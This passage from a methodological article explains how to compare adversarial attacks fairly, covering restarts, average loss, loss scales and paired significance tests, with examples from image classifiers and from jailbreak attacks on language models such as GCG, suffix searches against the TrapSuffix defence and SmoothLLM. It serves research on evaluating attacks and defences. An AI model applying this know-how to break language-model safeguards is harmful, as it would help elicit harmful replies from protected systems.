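The mean of single runs can also hide an advantage. Suppose the losses from two attacks are normally distributed with a mean of 1.0, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the second 0.4. The expected best of ten runs is about 1.15 for the first and 1.62 for the second. An attacker who can run an attack ten times should therefore choose the second, even though the means are equal. Ivković and colleagues also point out that greater variability can be an advantage for a search algorithm, whereas researchers in many other fields want less of it.

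Ivković and colleagues still think a result that beats the best known one is worth reporting, but as information about the problem rather than the algorithm. Similarly, we learn something important about the classifier from the 6.00, but much less about attack A.

They prefer to measure the algorithm by quantiles, which are results that a run matches or beats with a stated probability. One run has a 50% chance of reaching at least the median, so four independent runs have about a 94% chance of reaching it at least once. In the invented table, the medians are about 0.67 for A and 0.90 for B, and changing the 6.00 to 60 would not affect them.

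### The expected maximum of *k* starts

Another remedy is to estimate an attack's expected maximum loss over a fixed number of starts, *k*. After running *n* starts, a researcher can estimate this for any *k* smaller than *n* without running the attack again.

Sort the *n* losses from lowest to highest and call them *x*₍₁₎ to *x*₍ₙ₎. There are C(*n*, *k*) ways to choose *k* of them, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of different groups of *k* items in a set of *n*. The loss *x*₍ᵢ₎ is the highest in a group when the other *k* − 1 members all come from the *i* − 1 losses below it, which can happen in C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) ways. The average maximum over all possible groups is therefore

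expected maximum = Σᵢ *x*₍ᵢ₎ · C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*)

where any term with *i* < *k* is zero. When *k* is 1 the formula gives the mean, and when *k* equals *n* it gives the observed maximum.

For *k* = 2, the ten starting points form 45 pairs. Attack A's 6.00 is the higher loss in nine of them, its 1.05 is the higher in eight, its 0.95 in seven, and so on down to 0.30, which is never the higher. The sum for A is 82.94/45, or 1.84. The sum for B is 45.10/45, or 1.00. Here are the results for several values of *k*, with and without starting point 10:

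| *k* | A, all ten | B, all ten | A, without point 10 | B, without point 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.84 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 3.49 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| All | 6.00 | 1.20 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

The formula makes a comparison between 100 starts and 10 starts fair on average, because both can be reduced to *k* = 10. However, one dominant value can still determine which attack leads. Attack A leads in every row that includes starting point 10 and trails in the rest.

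The highest loss has a weight of *k*/*n*, the chance that a random group of *k* includes it. With *k* = 2, the loss of 6.00 contributes 1.20 to attack A's result of 1.84. This effectively assumes that a new start has a one in ten chance of producing such a loss. The real chance might be one in three or one in a thousand, and estimating it more accurately requires more starts.

When an attack restarts several times on each example, the formula should be applied to each example separately and the results averaged. Pooling all the runs would mix the benefit of restarting with differences between examples.

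The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and follow the same procedure, which isn't true of every attack. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. FAB starts each new run at a distance from the original input equal to half the smallest successful change so far, so later runs depend on earlier ones. Gowal and colleagues' attack aims at a different wrong class on each restart. For attacks like these, the whole sequence of restarts should count as one run.

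### The dispute over estimators

Research on tuning language-processing models has used the expected maximum in a similar way. Researchers often train a model many times with random settings and publish only the best result. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed plotting the expected best accuracy against the number of settings tried. In one of their comparisons, logistic regression, a simple classifier, was ahead with fewer than ten settings, and a neural network was ahead with more. They made no claims about larger numbers of settings than they had tried.

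Their formula differs slightly from the one above because it assumes the *k* results are drawn with replacement, so the same result can appear more than once. This changes the weight on *x*₍ᵢ₎ to (*i*^*k* − (*i* − 1)^*k*)/*n*^*k*. For attack A, the expected maximum falls from 1.84 to 1.78 when *k* is 2, and from 6.00 to 4.26 when *k* is 10. The second drop is large because ten draws with replacement often leave out the 6.00 result.

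*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that drawing with replacement gives an estimate that is too low on average. It proposed drawing without replacement, as in the formula above, which gives an unbiased estimate. In one case from its simulations, which were based on real tuning results, each model had 25 trials and the older formula, averaged over many samples, ranked the wrong model first for *k* from 20 to 25.

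They also tested bootstrap intervals for the expected maximum, using 50 trials. By *k* = 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. A bootstrap sample never includes a result higher than the highest one observed, so it gives little idea of what further runs might find.

In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied that an unbiased estimate can still be poor if it varies too much. In their simulation with 30 trials, the unbiased formula had the highest variance, and their original formula had the lowest mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. They then repeatedly drew sets of 15 to 30 trials from 100 real tuning trials for each of two models. The unbiased formula picked the worse model more often than the original did, so they recommended the original.

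However, in their second test, *k* equaled the number of trials drawn, so the unbiased formula put all its weight on the highest value and returned the observed maximum. The test is good evidence against ranking by observed maxima, but much weaker evidence about the unbiased formula when *k* is small. Dodge and colleagues also found that the estimators gave very similar curves with 100 trials.

When comparing attacks, it makes sense to use many more starts than *k*, so that the choice of formula hardly matters. The tuning studies may still make the estimates look more reliable than they are for attacks, because their scores could not exceed 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one extreme loss can distort either estimate much more.

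### How much restarts raise the maximum

How quickly the maximum loss on an example rises with restarts depends on how the losses vary between runs. The best-known evidence is the 2017 experiment by Mądry and colleagues described earlier. They started 100,000 runs from random points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, continued each run until the loss stopped rising, and found that the final losses for each image were tightly clustered. The losses clustered in both ordinary networks and networks trained to resist attacks, although they were much lower in the resistant networks.

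The runs ended at inputs about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, and the loss dipped along the straight line between any two. The loss therefore seemed to have many separate peaks of similar height within the set, so another restart would usually find a different peak but hardly raise the maximum. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would not find much higher peaks either.

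Even so, 100,000 random starts can miss an isolated higher peak. They have about a 95% chance of finding it if 3 in 100,000 starts lead there, and a 63% chance if only 1 in 100,000 does. The experiment is strong evidence that few starts lead to a much higher loss around those five examples, but it doesn't limit how high an undiscovered peak could be.

Restarts matter more in other cases. In later work, Gowal and colleagues constructed a second, more extreme version of their three-class example, in which an ordinary gradient attack with two runs succeeds only 25% of the time. If the runs are independent, the attack would succeed about 76% of the time with ten runs and about 94% with twenty. In such a case, most runs end at a harmless peak and a few at a harmful one, so the losses form two groups.

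They also tested a million random linear classifiers with three classes, counting only inputs that an attack could break. Two runs of the ordinary attack succeeded 96.16% of the time overall, but only 92.39% when just one wrong class could be reached. An attack that tries each wrong class in turn always succeeds on these classifiers. The size of the difference may not carry over to real networks, which are not linear, but the experiment shows how changing the loss can replace many extra restarts.

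The paper on FAB says that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on models trained for robustness, and cites 2018 work by Mosbach and colleagues for the latter point. Carlini and colleagues list the same work among the papers that exposed faulty tests of defences. Restarts can therefore change a model's measured accuracy enough to change the conclusion about it.

In other cases, restarts made little difference. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019) tested its three strongest models against attacks of 100 and 1,000 steps, with 1, 10 and 100 random starts per image, keeping the strongest result each time. It describes all three models as quite robust to the restarts. The randomised classifier described earlier also kept its accuracy under multiple restarts, once its developers had allowed for random rejections.

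When restarts stop finding higher losses, the attack may still have missed the maximum, because every restart uses the same loss function and search rule and may fail for the same reason. Mądry and colleagues reported accuracies under attack of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues later reduced the accuracy of the published models to 88.21% on MNIST with a better-tuned version of the same kind of attack, and to 44.03% on CIFAR-10 with their own attack. These drops are small, which fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that most peaks have similar losses. They also suggest that after a few dozen restarts without improvement, trying a different loss function or step size is probably a better use of the remaining compute than more restarts.

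## Average loss

An attack's average loss is the mean, over all starting points, of the highest loss each run reached. In the invented table at the beginning, it is 1.176 for attack A and 0.855 for attack B. It uses every starting point, unlike the maximum over all runs, and accounts for how high the loss rose in each run, unlike the success rate.

### Three ways to average a search

Papers also use "average loss" for two other quantities. Write *L*(*i*, *k*) for the loss at step *k* of the run from starting point *i*, with *n* starting points and steps numbered from 0 to *K*. The three averages are then:

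- average of best losses = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₖ *L*(*i*, *k*)
- average of final losses = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*i*, *K*)
- average over all steps = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ Σₖ *L*(*i*, *k*) / (*K* + 1) ]

They can rank attacks in different orders even with a single starting point, as three invented runs show:

| Attack | Losses at steps 0 to 4 | Best | Final | Average over steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.20, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
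| D | 0.20, 0.40, 0.70, 1.10, 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| E | 0.20, 0.50, 1.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Attack E reaches the highest loss, D has the highest final loss, and C has the highest average over steps. C's loss never exceeds 1.00, but it reaches that value in one step, and early progress raises the average. This measure may suit someone who might have to stop a search at any moment. However, the ranking depends on the length of the run. If C and D both stayed at their final losses for two more steps, D would have the higher average. A plot of the best loss so far against the budget shows the same early progress without mixing it with the final result.

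As with maximum loss, the best loss is usually the right one to record if the attacker can see the loss, and early stopping should be off for both attacks.

Some programs restart an attack only on examples it has not yet broken, so an average over all runs would count these hard examples several times. Taking the best loss for each example before averaging over examples gives every example the same weight. The average must also include examples on which the attack failed, because leaving them out can make a worse attack look better, as happened in Pigmans's thesis.

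### What the average estimates

Gowal and colleagues write the worst-case loss as an expected value over the data:

E [ max *L*(*x*′) over all *x*′ in *S*(*x*) ]

Here *S*(*x*) is the permitted set around example *x*. Each entry in the table is a lower bound on the true highest loss for its row, so the average of a column is a lower bound on the average of the true highest losses.

Comparing the average losses of two attacks shows directly which is the better optimiser. Suppose the true highest loss at starting point *i* is *M*ᵢ, which nobody knows. If attacks A and B reach losses *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ, they fall short of it by *M*ᵢ − *A*ᵢ and *M*ᵢ − *B*ᵢ. Subtracting A's average shortfall from B's cancels every *M*ᵢ and leaves A's average loss minus B's. In the invented table, A therefore falls short by 0.321 less than B on average, whatever the true maxima are. The argument requires both attacks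 to search the same permitted sets on the same model.

Average loss can also separate two attacks that both succeed 0% or 100% of the time. When success rates are slightly above 0%, comparing average losses can take far fewer starting points than comparing success rates. Suppose the best losses of two attacks follow normal distributions with means of 0.45 and 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.1, on a two-class classifier that errs when the loss is above 0.693. The attacks' success rates are about 0.8% and 2.7%. If their results are independent, detecting the difference from success rates takes about 11 times as many starting points as detecting it from average losses.

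### How one starting point can decide the average

Cross-entropy loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct label, and it has no upper limit. Each time an attack halves *p*, the loss rises by 0.693. The rise is the same whether *p* falls from 50% to 25%, which may change the predicted label, or from 0.25% to 0.125%, when the classifier already gives almost all the probability to wrong labels.

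An attack can therefore have the higher average loss because of one very confident error, as A does in the invented table. Without starting point 10, B's average is higher, at 0.817 to A's 0.640. With the other nine results unchanged, A has the higher average only if its loss at starting point 10 exceeds 2.79, which requires the probability of the correct label to fall below about 6%. If a program rounds *p* to zero before taking the logarithm, it records an infinite loss, and the average becomes infinite too.

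The 6.00 is a real result, so the researcher should not delete it. Ten starting points are too few to show how often the attack would produce another result like it, but reporting the average with and without the 6.00 at least shows readers how much it changes the average.

Attacks on language models are meant to lower the cross-entropy of a target text, which can't fall below zero but can be very high when an attack fails. The extreme values are therefore usually failures, and a single goal or model on which an attack fails badly can largely determine its average loss.

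*Claudini* gave each attack a budget of 10¹⁷ FLOPs to make a language model produce ten random tokens, and averaged the losses on held-out targets for each of five models. GCG had a lower mean loss over the five models (4.43) than a variant called SM-GCG (5.71). But on one model, Gemma-7B, GCG scored 5.04 and SM-GCG scored 12.62. Without Gemma-7B, the means are 4.28 for GCG and 3.98 for SM-GCG. SM-GCG had the lower loss on three of the five models.

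The benchmark plots each attack's mean loss against its median rank. It ranks the attacks separately on each of the five models, then takes the middle of each attack's five ranks. A very bad result on one model has little effect on the median rank but still shows in the mean. An attack with a good median rank and a poor mean therefore probably failed badly on at least one model, and a reader can then look for that model.

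### How the scale changes the ranking

A researcher can reverse the ranking in the invented table without removing any results, by converting each loss to the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. Since the loss is −ln *p*, this probability is 1 − e^(−loss). Losses of 0.30, 1.20 and 6.00 become 0.259, 0.699 and 0.998. B then has the higher average, 0.562 to 0.510.

Averaging the cross-entropies is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct label, which is 0.31 for A and 0.43 for B. A single probability close to zero lowers this mean sharply. The ordinary mean is 0.49 for A and 0.44 for B, and a single result among ten can lower it by at most 0.1.

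The correct scale depends on the purpose of the comparison. Cross-entropy suits a researcher who will train a model on the attack's inputs, because the training also uses cross-entropy. The probability of error is easier to interpret if the harm depends on how likely the model is to err and a rise from 99% to 99.9% matters little.

The scale of a model's scores also affects the loss. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by ten never changes which class scores highest, but it can greatly change the loss. If the wrong class in a two-class classifier scores 1 point more than the correct one, the cross-entropy is 1.31. Multiplying the scores by ten widens the gap to 10 points and raises the cross-entropy to about 10. Average losses from two different classifiers are therefore a poor guide to which one is easier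 to break.

Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022), in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compare three common losses. With *z* for the scores and *y* for the correct class, they are:

- cross-entropy = −*z*_y + ln Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ)
- margin loss = (highest score of a wrong class) − *z*_y
- difference of logits ratio (DLR) = margin loss / (highest score − third-highest score)

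Rescaling the scores changes cross-entropy and margin loss but not DLR, because the scaling factor cancels between DLR's numerator and denominator. DLR needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the invented table.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) studies a defence that randomly rescales the model's scores, so the loss an attacker measures differs from the true loss. An attacker who knows about the defence can get a better estimate by making several queries at each step. With 100 queries per step, the estimate followed the true loss closely, but with 20 it still differed significantly. Researchers comparing attacks on such a model should calculate both averages from the unscaled scores.

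Attacks often maximise different losses, so their average losses can't be compared directly. AutoAttack, for example, includes one version of APGD that uses cross-entropy and another that uses DLR, as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) notes. A researcher can instead save the inputs each attack finds and calculate the same loss for all of them. That loss may still favour the attack designed to maximise it, so the comparison is worth repeating with the other attack's loss.

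For language models, the average loss also depends on the length of the target texts, because researchers often sum the loss over all the tokens in each target. If the model gives every target token a probability of 90%, a ten-token target has a total loss of 1.05 and a twenty-token target has 2.11, so the longer target has twice the weight in the average. Dividing each loss by the number of tokens removes this effect, but the result no longer shows the probability of the whole text.

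### Median, trimmed mean, margin loss and mean rank

Several other summaries are less sensitive to extreme results, though each achieves this by discarding information. The invented table gives:

| Summary | Attack A | Attack B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cross-entropy | 1.176 | 0.855 | A |
| Mean probability of error | 0.510 | 0.562 | B |
| Median cross-entropy | 0.665 | 0.90 | B |
| Trimmed mean cross-entropy | 0.683 | 0.869 | B |
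| Mean margin loss | 0.426 | 0.255 | A |
| Mean rank (1 is better) | 1.3 | 1.7 | A |

The median is the middle loss, or the midpoint of the two middle losses when there are ten. It does not depend on how far the other losses lie from the middle, so it describes a typical run well. But if an attack breaks a classifier badly on 40% of examples and has no effect on the rest, the median reflects only the 60% where the attack fails.

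The trimmed mean in the table leaves out the highest and lowest loss for each attack and averages the other eight. It uses more of the data than the median, but someone has to decide how much to trim. It also leaves out starting points 1 and 10 for A but 8 and 10 for B, so the two averages cover different sets of starting points.

Subtracting B's loss from A's at each starting point compares the attacks on the same inputs and gives ten differences. Without the highest and lowest, they average −0.118, which favours B, but the median difference is +0.05, which favours A. This disagrees with the two separate medians because A leads by 0.05 or less at six starting points, while B leads by at least 0.60 at three. The median difference describes the typical result at one starting point and is not affected by how large B's three leads are.

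Margin loss is also sensitive to extreme results, because it has no upper limit either. In a two-class classifier, it equals ln(e^loss − 1), where "loss" is the cross-entropy, so A's 6.00 hardly changes and still gives A the higher mean. Without starting point 10, the mean margins are −0.193 for A and 0.190 for B. Margin loss has the advantage of a meaningful sign, which is positive when a wrong class has the highest score and negative when the correct class does.

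The mean rank averages an attack's rank over the starting points, where the attack with the higher loss gets rank 1 and the other gets rank 2. It ignores the size of each lead, so A's lead of 0.03 at starting point 4 counts as much as its lead of 4.80 at starting point 10. With two attacks, the mean rank contains the same information as the head-to-head count. With more attacks, it also depends on which others are in the comparison. If A beats B by a small margin on one input and several similar attacks fall between them, A ranks several places above B instead of one.

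A researcher who chooses among these summaries after seeing the results can make either attack look better. Researchers should therefore choose the summary before seeing the results, based on the question they want to answer. If very high losses matter in themselves, a summary that ignores them is unsuitable. If the claim is about typical performance, the median is usually better than the mean. Publishing the individual losses lets readers calculate the other summaries.

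### When a higher loss does not mean an error

The cross-entropy of a single run shows whether an attack on a two-class classifier succeeded, but it often doesn't when there are more classes, because the probability taken from the correct label can be spread over several wrong ones.

*Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) gives an example from CIFAR-10 in which an attack produced two altered versions of the same image. The classifier gave the correct label a probability of 30.25% in the first version, for a loss of 1.196, and 34.74% in the second, for a loss of 1.057. Yet it got only the second version wrong, because a wrong label there had a probability above 34.74%, whereas no wrong label in the first had more than 30.25%.

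If the correct label has a probability above 50%, no other label can be more likely, so the classifier is right whenever the loss is below 0.693. With ten classes, the correct label can still be the most likely at just over 10%, if the other nine share the rest almost equally. Its loss is then just under ln 10, or 2.30. Between 0.693 and 2.30, the loss alone doesn't show whether the attack succeeded. With 1,000 classes, the upper end of this range is 6.91.

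Margin loss avoids this problem for individual runs because its sign shows whether the input is misclassified, but it can still rise without changing the decision. In the three-class example of Gowal and colleagues described earlier, the search that climbs in the wrong direction raises the margin but never brings it above zero. The loss can also rise on inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. In both cases, the average loss increases while the number of errors stays the same.

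Gowal and colleagues found that attacks using cross-entropy and margin loss performed equally well on most models, with margin loss slightly better in some cases. Antoniou and colleagues argue that no single loss works best on every model. Their gradient attack, which switches between losses during a run, outperformed the single-loss versions on all 25 robust models they tested. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) warns that attacks that maximise a surrogate loss are known to make models look more robust than they are.

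Calibration, a theoretical guarantee used in training, does not remove the problem. A surrogate loss is calibrated if bringing its expected value close enough to the minimum always leads the model to choose the most probable label. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* gives a more formal definition. The guarantee concerns losses near their minimum, but an attack increases the loss, and calibration doesn't ensure that the input with the higher loss is the one the model gets wrong.

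### A defence that separates loss from success

The gap between loss and success can be much wider on language models, and a defence can be designed to widen it. In *TrapSuffix*, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models to mislead attacks that search for a short string to add to a harmful request. The training creates low points in the attacker's loss that don't lead to harmful replies, so a search may settle there and fail.

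Du and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence and could take more steps. A lower loss is better for this attack:

| Steps | Average loss | Standard deviation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.190 | 0.512 | 0.0% |
| 2,000 | 1.070 | 0.423 | 0.0% |
| 4,000 | 0.952 | 0.367 | 0.0% |

Increasing the number of steps from 1,000 to 4,000 improved the average loss by 20%, but the attack never succeeded. The longer attack is clearly the better optimiser by average loss, even though the extra steps made no visible difference to whether it broke the model.

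This doesn't prove that the true success rate was zero. Du and colleagues used 25 requests in another test of an attacker who knew about the defence, and zero successes in 25 requests would still be consistent with a true rate of about 11%. The loss might also have to fall much further before the model gives a harmful reply.

Their definition of success is also unusually strict. The judge has to score the reply 5 out of 5, and the string must not contain any of the rare tokens that the defence uses to trace attacks. For one attack, all 91 harmful replies came from traceable strings, so its success rate counted as zero. The token rule probably doesn't explain the zeros in the table above. When an attacker in the 25-request test knew all the tokens to avoid, none of the strings contained them, and the success rate was still zero.

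Average loss is even more misleading when comparing defended models with undefended ones. In tests by Du and colleagues, GCG drew harmful replies to 106 of 300 requests on the undefended models but only 9 on the defended ones, even counting the traceable strings. Yet the loss of the two attacks they tracked, as a fraction of its starting value, was consistently lower on the defended models, which would normally suggest that the attacks were working better there. Dividing by the starting loss may partly explain this, because the defence can change the starting loss too.

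This is an extreme case, because the training was meant to break the connection between loss and success. In other settings the connection can be close, but it needs checking on inputs the attack did not use in its search. In *Claudini*, one attack lowered the loss on its single training request to 0.01 but succeeded on only 30% of 40 held-out requests, while another lowered it only to 0.13 but succeeded on 80%. The loss on the held-out requests was a much better guide to success, and ranked the five attacks tested in the same order as their success rates.

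A researcher can sort the runs by loss and check whether success becomes more common as the loss improves, but only if some runs succeed. When every attack has a 0% success rate, a better average loss is evidence of better optimisation, but it can't show that the attack is any closer to breaking the model.

### Goals of unequal difficulty

The average loss also depends on which goals the attack improves. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that averaging the loss over goals favours easy ones, because the loss on a goal can keep falling after the attack has succeeded.

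Suppose an attack on a language model has ten goals. It succeeds on eight, with a loss of 0.30 each, and fails on two, with a loss of 2.00 each. One new version lowers the loss on the eight easy goals to 0.10 and leaves the other two unchanged, for an average of 0.48. A second version leaves the easy goals unchanged and lowers the loss on the two hard ones to 1.30, which happens to be enough for success. Its average loss is 0.50, slightly worse than the first version's, even though it succeeds on all ten goals and the first version succeeds on only eight.

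Xiao and colleagues also average the loss over only a fixed share of the goals, those with the highest losses. With a share of 20%, this average is 2.00 for the first version and 1.30 for the second, so the second version does better. However, when the hardest goals differ between two attacks, the average covers different goals for each. Researchers can compare both attacks on the same hard goals by choosing those goals in advance, based on a pilot run with other attacks.

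## Head-to-head counts from shared starting points

A head-to-head count runs both attacks from each starting point and records which one reaches the higher loss. In the invented table at the beginning, attack A reaches the higher loss from seven starting points and attack B from three. Each starting point counts once, so starting point 10 can't dominate the result the way it dominates A's average loss.

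### How to count

1. Save the exact input for each starting point, including any random offset.
2. Run both attacks from that input, on the same model and with the same permitted set and budget.
3. Calculate the highest loss each run reached, using the same loss function for both attacks.
4. Give the win to the attack with the higher loss, or record a tie under a rule fixed in advance.
5. Report the wins for each attack and the number of ties.

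Many attacks add their own random offset before the first step. The researcher has to turn this off or give both attacks the same offset so that they share a starting point.

The rule for ties can change which attack wins. If only exactly equal losses count as ties, attack A leads attack B by 7 to 3. If any difference below 0.1 counts as a tie, six of A's wins become ties and B leads by 3 to 1. A tolerance makes sense when small differences have no practical meaning or could come from rounding, but a researcher who sets it after seeing the losses can pick a value that favors one attack.

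A's share of wins estimates the chance that A will reach a higher loss than B from a new starting point of the same kind. With 7 wins in 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%.

Unlike the averages, the count doesn't depend on the scale of the loss. Converting the cross-entropies to probabilities of error reversed the order of the two averages but left the count at 7 to 3, because a higher cross-entropy always gives a higher probability of error. A different loss function can still change the count. In a classifier with more than two classes, the input with the higher cross-entropy may have the lower margin loss.

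### What pairing gains

Some inputs are easy to attack and others are hard, and this variation can hide a real difference between two attacks. Running both attacks from the same inputs removes the part of the variation that they share. For the losses *A* and *B* that two attacks reach from the same starting point,

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance is positive when inputs that give one attack a high loss also tend to give the other a high loss. For example, if each attack's losses have a variance of 0.25 and the correlation between them is 0.9, the covariance is 0.225 and the difference has a variance of 0.05. With separate sets of inputs, the covariance would be zero and the difference would have a variance of 0.50. The paired comparison in this example therefore needs a tenth as many runs to estimate the average difference with the same precision.

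Pairing doesn't help when the covariance is zero. This can happen because all the inputs are about equally hard, so the losses vary only because of the attacks' random choices, or because the features that make an input hard for one attack are different from those that make it hard for the other. The covariance can also be negative, if each attack does well on inputs where the other does badly. The difference in loss then varies more than it would with separate inputs, and a test that ignores the pairing will overstate the evidence.

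In the invented table, pairing helps only a little. The variances are 2.94 for A and 0.06 for B, and the covariance is 0.21, so the difference has a variance of 2.58 instead of 3.00. The standard error of the average difference falls from 0.55 to 0.51. Most of the variance comes from A's loss of 6.00, and pairing can't remove variation that appears in only one attack's losses.

### Three tests for paired results

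A significance test gives a *p*-value, the chance of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if there were no real difference between the attacks. Three tests suit paired results, and they differ in how much of the information in each pair they use.

The sign test uses only the winner of each contest and leaves out ties. If the attacks were equally likely to win each contest, the wins would behave like tosses of a fair coin. Ten tosses split 7 to 3 or more unevenly, in either direction, in 352 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so *p* = 0.34. A would have needed at least nine wins in ten for a *p*-value below the usual 0.05. With 30 starting points, the same 70% share of wins, 21 to 9, would give *p* = 0.04.

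McNemar's test compares success rates. For the invented table, the pairs are:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 5 | 0 |
| A fails | 3 | 2 |

Only the starting points where one attack succeeds and the other fails can show a difference. There are three of these, and B succeeds at all three. If each attack were equally likely to be the one that succeeds, the same attack would succeed at all three a quarter of the time, so *p* = 0.25. Even if one attack succeeded at every such point, there would have to be at least six of them for *p* to fall below 0.05.

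*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare language models on 164 programming problems with and without sabotage. The test checks whether the number of problems solved only without sabotage (*b*) and the number solved only with it (*c*) differ by more than chance would explain. The study used an exact binomial test when *b* + *c* was below 25 and a chi-squared approximation otherwise.

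The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each difference, but only through its rank:

1. Subtract B's loss from A's at each starting point, and drop any zeros.
2. Rank the differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs. Equal differences share the average of their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of A's wins and of B's wins separately.

A's lead of 0.03 gets rank 1, its five leads of 0.05 get rank 4 each, and its lead of 4.80 gets rank 10, for a total of 31. B's leads of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65 get ranks 7, 8 and 9, for a total of 24. The totals are close because B's wins, though fewer, are larger than all but one of A's. If the differences were symmetric around zero, rank sums at least this unequal would occur about 76% of the time. A's largest lead would still get rank 10 if it were 48 instead of 4.80.

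The rank sums do depend on the scale. When the losses are converted to probabilities of error, they become 29 and 26.

All three *p*-values are far above 0.05, and which attack comes out ahead depends on the test. The researcher should choose one test before the experiment. McNemar's test suits a claim about how often the attacks break the model, and the sign test suits a claim about which attack usually reaches the higher loss. The Wilcoxon test suits a claim about the typical difference in loss, if the differences are roughly symmetric.

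The tests also assume that the pairs are independent. *Validation-Guided Prompt Selection for Differential Morphing Attack Detection* (2026) compared written prompts for a model that detects morphed face images. Its pairs were not independent, because it used three attacks for each of 40 people. The selected prompt missed fewer attacks than a second prompt for 13 people and tied with it for the other 27. Counted by attack, the selected prompt was right and the second wrong 15 times, and the reverse never happened, which gives *p* = 0.00006. Counted by person, the score is 13 to 0, which gives *p* = 0.0002. The difference doesn't matter here, but it could in a closer comparison. The study based its main analysis on resampling whole people and used McNemar's test only as supplementary evidence. Similarly, if a researcher runs two attacks from five offsets around each of 20 photographs, the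 comparison has 20 independent units, not 100.

When a study compares many attacks, some pairs will differ by chance, and even eight attacks form 28 pairs. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* ran ten tests for each style of prompt and applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires the smallest of ten *p*-values to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

### What an unpaired test costs

Researchers who test language models often have paired data but don't use it. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) listed papers from the previous three years that report attack success rates, and found that only about 5% of them included statistical tests of how those rates vary.

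Some papers that use statistical tests ignore the pairing. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, sent the same 100 attack prompts to six language models with and without several defences. One defence, SmoothLLM, makes randomly altered copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. With it, the attack success rate on the model Granite 4.1 fell from 56% to 49%. They used a chi-squared test, which treats the two groups of 100 results as unrelated, and found *p* ≈ 0.32. They acknowledge that their tests are unpaired.

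The same two success rates could come from very different pairs of results:

| Attack succeeds only without the defence | Attack succeeds only with the defence | *p* in McNemar's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 51 | 44 | 0.54 |

If the defence stopped seven attacks and let no new ones through, the improvement would be statistically significant. If it stopped 51 and let 44 others through, the evidence would be weaker than the unpaired test suggests. An unpaired test doesn't distinguish these cases, even though the experiment produced the data to do so.

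Two success rates are sometimes enough to put an upper limit on the paired *p*-value. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the rewriting attack succeeded on 32 of 50 requests to Vicuna, and DeepInception succeeded on 16 of the same 50. The *p*-value is largest if the two attacks never succeeded on the same request, and even then the 32 to 16 split gives *p* ≈ 0.03. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of requests, though the unequal budgets described earlier still make the comparison unfair.

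### How a count can mislead

A head-to-head count ignores the size of each win. Reporting only "7 to 3" would hide that six of A's seven wins are by 0.05 or less, while B's three are by 0.60 or more. Listing the differences, or at least the median size of each attack's wins, would show this.

A *p*-value doesn't show how large an advantage is either. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks by combining parts of known ones and tested 1,690 claims that one part works better than another under a given condition. For each claim, they ran a Wilcoxon test and reported the share of pairs in which the supposedly better part won. In one condition, attacks that used cross-entropy beat those that used the loss from the C&W attack in only 61% of pairs, yet the *p*-value was below 0.000005. With enough pairs, even a modest majority is highly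 significant, so the share of wins is worth reporting too, though it doesn't show how large the wins were.

With one run per starting point, some wins are luck. Suppose the loss each attack reaches from a given input is normally distributed across runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the leads in the table are the true average leads. An attack with a true lead of 0.05 would then win a single contest only about 64% of the time. Repeating the experiment from the same ten inputs would give A more wins about 28% of the time, B more wins about 40% of the time, and a 5–5 draw otherwise. The original 7 to 3 would have been an unusually good result for A.

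Running each attack once from each of many inputs is still a sound way to estimate how often one run of A beats one run of B. Finding out which inputs suit which attack requires several runs from each input, so that the researcher can compare the attacks' average losses there. If an attack has a true lead of 0.05 at an input, averaging 25 runs of each attack would raise its chance of winning from 64% to about 96%.

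Counts can also go round in a circle when there are more than two attacks. Suppose three attacks reach these losses:

| Starting point | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

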